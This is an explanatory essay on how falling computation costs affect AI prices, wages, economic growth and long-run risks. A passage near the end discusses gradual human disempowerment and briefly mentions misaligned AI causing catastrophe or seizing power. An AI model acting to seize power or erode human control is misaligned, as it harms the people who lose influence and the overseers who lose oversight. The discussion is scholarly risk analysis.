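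Quantum mechanics sets the most distant limit, by restricting how fast a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Reaching this rate would require using all the energy in the matter's mass for computing, so the limit won't affect prices in the foreseeable future.

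### What the brain shows is possible

The brain is better evidence of what a working machine can do, because it already exists. To compare its efficiency with a chip's, we need to know how many operations a second it performs, and estimates of that number vary enormously.

Hans Moravec, whose formula for computer power Nordhaus used, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. The method's main weakness is its assumption that a gram of brain does as much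 computing as a gram of retina.

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compares several methods of estimating the answer. One method counts the signals passing through the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method scales up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, as Moravec did. A third applies the Landauer limit to the brain's energy use, which gives an upper bound of about 10²² operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

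| Estimate | Operations per second | Picojoules per operation at 25 watts | Brain compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of signal count | 10¹³ | 2.5 | 3.5 times less efficient |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.25 | 3 times more efficient |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.025 | 29 times more efficient |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00125 | 570 times more efficient |
| Carlsmith, high end of signal count | 10¹⁷ | 0.00025 | 2,900 times more efficient |

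So the H100 may already be more efficient than the brain, or thousands of times less efficient. But even on the highest estimate in the table, the brain uses about as much energy per operation as a 4-bit chip would at the estimated limit of silicon.

Comparing brains and chips by operations per second may mislead even if the estimate for the brain is good. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so these figures measure the work a computer would need to do to imitate them, and a better algorithm might need far less. The brain also keeps its memories in the same synapses that process its signals, whereas a chip spends much of its energy fetching data. Communication takes energy in the brain too, and Scientific American reports that it accounts for four-fifths of the energy used by the human cortex. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would also need the right program to think like a person.

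Comparing the energy that brains and computers need for a whole task is safer. A brain can do an hour of skilled work on 25 watt-hours, which would cost about 0.2 cents at US industrial electricity prices. Human-level thinking is therefore physically possible on that much energy, although nobody knows whether engineers can build it in silicon. The human brain isn't the lower limit, since pigeon neurons use a third as much energy.

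### Electricity as a price floor

Sam Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that as data centre production is automated, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 35,000 queries.

Epoch AI has modelled the cost of a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which lets us test how close the industry is to this. All the servers use Nvidia's GB200 system, and the total cost is $8.5 billion a year. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use. Electricity then costs:

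1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion a year

That is 7% of the total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% and all running costs at $0.9 billion a year. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* reports that a rack of 72 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, so the hourly cost of one chip divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the cost | Share | Cost per chip-hour |
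|---|---|---|
| Servers | 60% | $1.07 |
| Networking, buildings, land and other capital | 29% | $0.52 |
| Electricity | 7% | $0.12 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | 4% | $0.06 |
| Total (parts rounded) | 100% | $1.78 |

Renters pay much more than this. Silicon Data's price for the B200, the chip in these racks, was $6.94 an hour in November 2026, so electricity was less than 2% of the rent.

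Altman's forecast is about the long run, so electricity's small share of the cost today doesn't refute it. But if everything except electricity became free, the cost would fall only 14-fold, about as much as the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen each year. The electricity cost of a task can also fall, because better chips and algorithms reduce the energy it needs.

That also slows the convergence. If all other costs per operation kept falling as fast as chip prices have (a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar) and energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, electricity would take about 40 years to reach half the total cost. If energy efficiency instead hit the silicon limit in 15 years while everything else kept getting cheaper, electricity would reach half the total about four years after that. Altman's forecast therefore depends on hardware continuing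 to get cheaper after it stops getting more energy-efficient, which automated factories might achieve.

### Capital, land and materials

If chips improve more slowly, their owners can keep them longer. A chip is worth replacing once its running costs exceed the full cost of doing the same work on a new one. Running costs are now about 11% of the total cost. With performance per dollar growing by 49% a year, a chip reaches that point after about five and a half years. If growth slowed to 15%, it would take 16 years. A shortage of electricity or space would make it worth replacing chips sooner, because a new chip does more with each kilowatt.

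A chip that lasts longer costs less per hour of use, but interest limits the savings. At 10% interest, paying off a $30,000 chip takes $7,900 a year over five years, or $4,900 a year over ten. Even if the chip lasted forever, the owner would still give up $3,000 a year in interest. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, or $600 a year, which is a fifth of that interest. Electricity could determine the price of computation only if hardware became much cheaper.

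Much of the price of a chip is profit. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering specialised chips is becoming comparable with the cost of manufacturing them, before the maker's markup. Stronger competition could therefore lower chip prices and raise electricity's share of the cost of computation without any automation. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, and the silicon that does the calculating only 13 to 14%. Smaller transistors in the processor therefore won't cut the total much unless memory gets cheaper too.

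The split also shows why reversible chips will be hard to sell for now. If a reversible server costs the same as an ordinary one, replacing each chip with two running at half speed would double the cost of servers to $2.14 an hour. Even if this halved every other cost, the total would rise from $1.78 to about $2.49. Under these assumptions, the switch would save money only if servers made up less than a third of the original total.

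TheCUBE Research objects that the 7% figure understates the importance of electricity, because it is a share of a total that includes chips the owner has already paid for. It cites David Leitch of ITK Research, who modelled a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s and estimated that energy was about 9% of the four-year total but 32% of cash running costs. This matters most in a glut. An owner with idle chips gains by accepting any price above the running cost, so prices could fall close to the cost of electricity and upkeep for a while. But nobody would build new data centres at that level, so those prices couldn't last while demand was growing.

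Electricity prices vary widely between countries. At published tariffs, a GB200 rack running at full power would use $116,000 of electricity a year in Finland and $397,000 in Ireland, compared with about $780,000 a year for the rack itself. Large buyers negotiate lower rates, but electricity could become a major cost in some countries long before it does in others.

Growing demand for computing can also push up the price of electricity. In the largest US power market, the price that suppliers receive for guaranteeing capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29. The market's independent monitor attributes 46% of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centres. In Texas, applications to connect to the grid, about 90% of them from data centres, total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Developers won't build all of these projects.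 But if factories could produce cheap data centres automatically, power plants and land with a grid connection would become the scarce inputs, and their owners could charge more.

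## What cheap machine intelligence does to wages and growth

When the price of an input falls, the people who buy it gain and the people who sell a substitute lose. Machine intelligence is a substitute for human work, the source of most income in rich economies, so cheap AI could have a large effect on wages. It could also raise growth by making goods cheaper to produce and speeding up research.

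### A ceiling on pay

When a machine can do a task as well as a person, employers have little reason to pay the person more than the machine would cost:

highest hourly pay for a task = cost of having a machine do it / hours a person needs

If an AI system writes a market report for $60 and an analyst needs two hours to write the same report, the analyst can't charge more than $30 an hour for this work. If the system's price falls fivefold to $12, that ceiling drops to $6 an hour. Pay can stay above the ceiling for a while, because contracts take time to run out and employers take time to learn what the system can do. Checking the system's work also adds to its cost. If each report takes $40 of someone's time to check, the ceiling after the price cut is $26 an hour instead of $6.

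The ceiling limits pay for a single task rather than a worker's total pay. An analyst who writes reports and advises clients can spend more time advising, and cheaper reports may make that advice more valuable. The analyst's total pay falls only if machines can do most of the job, or if so many people move into the remaining tasks that pay for those falls too.

People can still earn good wages when machines are better at everything, as long as there aren't enough machines to do all the work. This follows from what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI chip can make 100 software fixes or handle 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can make one fix or handle five calls. Each call then takes the place of ten fixes if the chip handles it, but only a fifth of a fix if the person does. If a fix is worth $1, an hour on the chip rents for $100, so a call handled by machine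 costs $10. A person answering five calls an hour can therefore earn up to $50.

If manufacturers make so many chips that a chip-hour rents for $2, a call handled by machine costs 20 cents and the person can earn at most $1 an hour, although neither the chip nor the person has become better or worse at any task. Software fixes now cost 2 cents each, so $1 buys more of them than before, but it may not buy more food or housing.

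### When computing power is abundant

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models where this process ends. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that each kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computation. He includes physical and social work, reasoning that enough computation could make up for a therapist's human touch. He also assumes competitive markets and unlimited growth in the world's computing power.

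Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and live performance may be supplementary. Machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them, even where people have a comparative advantage. If machines only fixed software and left calls to people, for example, the number of fixes would keep growing while the number of calls would not. Extra fixes would soon be worth very little, so it would be more valuable to use some chips for calls.

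If all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

wage = A × computing power needed to replace one worker

A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. Workers and computing power now add to output separately, so more computing power no longer makes workers more valuable. The price of computing power falls during the transition but levels off at A, and wages level off with it. Workers in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than this level, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

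Current chip rents give a rough estimate of the ceiling on wages. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ and rented for $3.10 an hour in November 2026. If the software existed, replacing a person's thinking would therefore cost between $31 and $3,100 an hour. A ceiling of $31 would already hold down many professional salaries, while one of $3,100 would affect almost nobody.

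Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero in the model because computing power keeps growing faster than the population. This could take years. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate from early 2023, while 8 billion brains would perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ a second. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as the peak speed of the world's AI chips recently did, it would match all human brains 12 to 17 years after that estimate.

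Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If a representative 1% of them left to run an economy without AI, they would produce what that many people produced before. In a competitive market, people already work where they add most to output, so their current pay must be at least that high. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If workers also need land or energy, they have to bid against the AI economy for them.

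Individual workers' wages can still fall. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If software is the constraint, enough chips are already available when AI gains a new ability, so pay drops immediately for workers whose last hard-to-automate task it can now do.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. They rank tasks by how much computation each takes and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. Automation pushes wages down by taking tasks away from workers, but it also pushes them up by making investment more profitable, because more capital raises the value of the tasks that only people can do.

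| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

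Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year after full automation. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (late 2023), Korinek gave each of the first three scenarios a probability above 10%.

In the model, wages collapse before machines can do every task. At the initial level of capital, this happens once machines can do about 82% of tasks. Workers are then so crowded into the other 18% that some return to automated tasks, where they earn only what a machine would. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, or by 64%.

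This doesn't contradict Restrepo's result, because his workers start with no capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers need buildings and tools, and the return on capital more than triples when machines can do everything. People who carried on without AI would have to pay that higher return, which would consume their former wages.

In this model, faster automation can help workers, up to a point. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages collapse only if the rate stays above 18%. These figures depend on the assumed saving behaviour and on an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so they illustrate how the pace of automation affects wages and aren't forecasts. Korinek and Suh also find that if society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing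 even when machines could do everything.

Scarce natural resources make things worse for workers. If land and minerals earn 10% of all income and their supply is fixed, then after full automation a tenfold increase in capital and labour combined lowers the wage by about 21% and raises resource owners' income almost eightfold. A worker who owns nothing therefore gets poorer, though one who owns some land may do well.

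### Weak links

If AI made a third of all work free, economists who study weak links would expect output to rise much less than people might think, because most production needs many different tasks and the ones that AI had not made free would limit output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions.

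Suppose tasks that take a share s of spending become free, and the people and machines that did them move to other tasks. If σ is below 1, the cost of a unit of output is:

cost = (sum of weight × price^(1−σ) over all tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

Each task's share of the sum is its share of spending. The free tasks drop out, which leaves 1 − s of the sum, so the same resources produce more output by this factor:

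output gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

If half of spending is on the free tasks, output doubles at σ = 0 and quadruples at σ = 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a smaller exponent, σ/(1−σ), because it keeps the inputs to all other tasks fixed. Its formula therefore gives the gain before anyone has changed jobs. The table compares the two formulas.

| Tasks that become free | σ | Gain if nobody changes jobs | Gain if freed inputs move |
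|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software, 2% of spending | 0.5 | 2% | 4.1% |
| Half of all labour, 33% of spending | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Half of all labour, 33% of spending | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that cognitive work makes up half of all labour. At σ = 0.3, they report that infinitely productive machines doing this work would raise output by 18%, which looks tiny. Much of the gain this figure leaves out would come from moving a third of the economy's resources into work such as nursing and construction, which would take years of retraining. Even with that move, output would less than double.

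The value of σ matters because, if it were 1 or more, making a single task free would raise output without limit. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, arguing that it should be lower than those estimates because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. The share of US business income going to computers also suggests that σ is low. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

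### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that information technology was about to sharply accelerate economic growth. Computation had become vastly cheaper, but electronic output can't replace food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. So he asked how well information can substitute for other goods and inputs.

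On the demand side, growth would rise if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Over the whole period, categories whose prices fell tended to lose share of spending, which implies a price elasticity of demand below 1. Fast-improving sectors therefore tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Total spending on AI tokens has grown as their price has fallen, but the market is still small and very new.

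On the supply side, Nordhaus simulated an economy in which information capital improves by 10% a year and substitutes easily for labour, with an elasticity of 1.25 according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. Growth in this economy accelerates even though innovation doesn't. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four. The model predicted that productivity growth would speed up, but it was slowing. It also predicted that capital's share of income would approach 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper, reports his conclusion that a singularity won't come before 2100.

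Capital's share has risen since then. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% for US business in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%, which fits Nordhaus's conclusion.

Nordhaus's tests are better evidence that a singularity had not begun than that one will never happen. His data predate modern language models, and his simulated economy has a fixed elasticity of substitution. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because machines gradually take over the tasks that hold growth back. Before growth explodes, the economy in that model could fail most of Nordhaus's tests.

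### How fast growth might accelerate

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines for tasks they had already automated, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Growth has come mostly from using fast-improving machines for more tasks.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research makes more automation possible. In one version, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs, as in US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches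 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The second version already runs ahead of the real economy, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate. The first starts slowly but is much closer to an explosion than it looks. Its feedback strength is 0.95, and growth explodes at anything above 1. Its long-run growth rate is 19% a year, but it takes a very long time to get there. For the next 75 years, its path is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

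For the historical calibration, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general argument about weak links would still hold, but the forecast dates deserve little weight.

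Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation much earlier than Jones does. The post also disputes the assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti count a new method as a better way of doing an old task, as when farmers switched from tilling by hand to using a tractor. But if AI lets firms drop a task altogether, a weak link can disappear without being automated.

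### AI that makes AI cheaper

Cheaper AI can also do more of the research that makes AI cheaper. In the simplest model of this feedback, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes, the amount of AI research labour is computing power, C, times efficiency, A. Efficiency then improves at this rate:

growth rate of A = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by 15%. If β is 1, each doubling slows it by 13%.

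Tadepalli objects that this model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. In his model, human researchers do the remaining tasks, and the tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The model holds computing power and the number of people fixed.

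Neither kind of progress can sustain an acceleration alone. If AI gets more efficient but can't do new tasks, people become the weak link. If it can do new tasks but doesn't get more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more work. Even with unlimited computing power, research can't exceed this limit:

maximum research = number of researchers × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

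This applies the weak-links formula to a laboratory. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, halving the share of the work that only people can do raises the limit almost sixfold.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

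Growth rates in this paragraph are logarithmic. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grows by 0.86 a year. He estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. He measures capability by METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before, and that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in horizons. These figures give capability returns of about 3.5.

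Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the combinations, and the efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The estimates of efficiency progress in earlier sections differ widely, so the table shows the efficiency returns that several of them imply.

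| Estimate of efficiency progress | Logarithmic rate per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Prices of open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Catch-up in training, median | 2.77 | 3.2 |

The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. If research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, it grew by about 1.15 a year, and Tadepalli's average gives efficiency returns of only 0.8. Other researchers' central estimates of similar ratios run from 0.83 for computer chess to Epoch AI's 1.89 for language models.

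The capability figure looks safer, but it relies on a 60% estimate from only the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour would cut capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

Direct evidence from inside the laboratories would be better. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI speeds up their research, but Tadepalli notes that developers publish different statistics and that nobody knows which matter most. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to measure capability.

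His model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. He cites one study that found computing power easily replaces research staff when it counted all research computing, but can't replace them at all when it counted only the largest experiments. If new ideas need tests on the largest models, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

In Restrepo's model, AI also does science, but growth doesn't explode. If computing power grows at a steady rate g, output eventually grows at g × (1 + 1/β), which is a third faster than computing power when β is 3. The main difference between the two models is that Restrepo lets the number of chips grow but assumes that the computation each task needs stops falling, while Tadepalli fixes the number of chips and lets efficiency improve without limit. An explosion driven by software alone therefore requires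 algorithms to keep improving for a long time.

### Reasons to expect a slow start

Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on his essay to argue that AI could advance very rapidly and still add little to growth for a decade or two.

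Weak links exist within firms as well as between industries. Suppose a company takes ten days to approve a loan, two for analysis and eight for collecting documents and waiting for signatures. If AI does the analysis instantly, approval still takes eight days. To gain more, the company has to change who signs what, and perhaps persuade a regulator to accept the change. The very low median spending in Ramp's data suggests that most firms have barely started.

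Much work is also physical. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots may eventually do both, but building and running them requires factories and power plants, which take years to construct. The wait delays growth even if software improves very quickly, and keeps wages up in the jobs that remain.

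Even economists who expect small gains from AI disagree about their size. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the added growth would raise output by less than 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7% on theirs.

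## What falling costs imply for the long-run future of civilisation

Cheap machine intelligence could change not only wages and growth but also who is able to do great harm, how far governments and companies depend on people, and how many minds exist. Philosophers and AI researchers have based arguments about the future of civilisation on each of these possibilities. Falling prices support part of each argument, but each also depends on premises that price data can't settle, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

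### Dangerous abilities get cheaper too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. In one example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, when someone with $1,000 could train a better one. If everyone benefits equally from cheaper computation, the biggest spenders reach each new ability first and everyone else gets it later.

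The argument for worrying about this runs as follows:

- Large developers will at some point train models that can help someone cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological weapon.
- The cost of reproducing any ability keeps falling, so many more people will eventually have it.
- A few of those people will want to use it.
- Therefore, mass harm becomes likely unless something else prevents it.

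How long the rest of the world takes to catch up depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year and algorithms cut the operations needed 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a group with $1 million could afford to match such a model after 3.3 years. At the 16-fold median rate for developers catching up with the frontier, it would take less than a year and a half.

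An ability can spread much faster if a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, because others can then use the model without training their own. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer can't take back published parameters, but if it sells access instead, it can still add safeguards or cut off a user.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if one of these abilities were destructive enough to devastate civilisation. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he thinks we were lucky that nothing easier works. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless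 the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

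Falling costs matter here because of simple multiplication:

expected number of attackers = people able to attack × share of them willing to

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. At a rate of one in a million, if only 1,000 specialists can build a weapon that destroys cities, there is a 0.1% chance that any of them would use it. If ten million people can build it, we should expect ten to use it. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing people would cut the risk to civilisation by only 5 to 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million to a billion people, and across most of that range, halving the number of attackers would not change whether civilisation was devastated.

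He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger global governance combined with policing that can stop almost any attack in advance, and cheap computation would make such policing affordable. He calculates that if constant monitoring by cameras, microphones and AI cost about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output. A guard paid $10 an hour to watch one person for 16 hours a day would cost $58,400 a year, about 400 times as much. An AI system that started out as expensive as the guard would reach $140 in under three years if its cost fell tenfold a year. But Bostrom warns that the same system could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh that danger.

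A less drastic response is to find out early what new models can do. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, pointed out that testing costs most at the only time when it gives much warning. Reasoning models perform better when users spend more on running them, so finding the limits of a new model is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year for thorough testing. Soon afterwards, the same abilities become cheap and many people can use them.

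Spending more on tests doesn't always reveal more, either. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one agent cost $2,828 to run on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another got 57.6% right for $1,686. Someone who had tested only the first would have badly underestimated what AI could do. Still, a few million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the harder problem is probably getting someone to pay for the tests and act on the results.

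The main objection to this argument is that defenders get cheaper tools too. The largest developers will usually have better models than any attacker and can run more copies of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this lead to find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. The lead shrinks if models approach a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Some attacks may also be much easier to carry out than to defend against. For example, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

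However, attackers face weak links just as businesses do. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a design, and AI makes only some of these cheaper. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their customers. Cheap copies of an ability may be less reliable than the original, since Epoch AI considers heavily distilled models more brittle. The argument is therefore most worrying for attacks that need little besides intelligence, or that need only one success in many attempts.

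### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that involves no attack at all. They argue roughly as follows:

- Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
- Cheap AI reduces that dependence.
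- Votes, laws and property rights won't fully make up for the loss, because competition rewards whoever hands over the most decisions to AI.
- Therefore, institutions will gradually stop serving people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could become permanent and might end in extinction. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

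The process could start well before AI replaces people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work will come to reflect those values less while people are still nominally doing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People could meet both conditions and still be numerous and rich.

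The most detailed criticism, an online post titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies and the computers. Their AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax whatever income AI systems earn. As long as people have most of the money, they decide what gets made, including films and news. Its author considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power to well-behaved AI than that a few people take nearly all of it, or that misaligned AI (systems with aims their makers didn't intend) causes a catastrophe. The author also thinks that handing decisions to AI that really serves people could be an improvement, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

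Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. They also think that people can keep formal power after losing real control. For example, the British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how it spends them. But this example also supports the critics, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than by gradually becoming unnecessary.

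The criticism about ownership seems right, but it is little comfort to most people because capital is very unevenly distributed. Someone who owns no capital loses influence whether that influence passes to machines or to a few hundred shareholders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as onlookers and include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People have fought back before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union better placed than the United States to protect displaced workers. He thinks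 the expectation of powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before such AI arrives.

This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely. But by Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, who have much less leverage if AI can do their work. Resistance is therefore probably most effective while AI is still too expensive or unreliable to replace the people resisting. After that, they would have to rely on votes, courts or force.

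### Very many minds

Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. Copying a program takes minutes, so cheap computation could greatly increase the number of minds:

- Some future programs will be able to do most of what people do.
- Copying such a program costs almost nothing, and running it gets cheaper as computing does.
- Owners will make more copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run.
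- Therefore, there will be enormous numbers of copies, and each will earn little more than its running cost.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a version of this scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone designs an AI that works as well. Employers then make many copies of the few hundred most productive people. Competition between the copies pushes their pay down to about the cost of their hardware, so they spend most of their time working. Hanson thinks most of them would still find their lives worth living.

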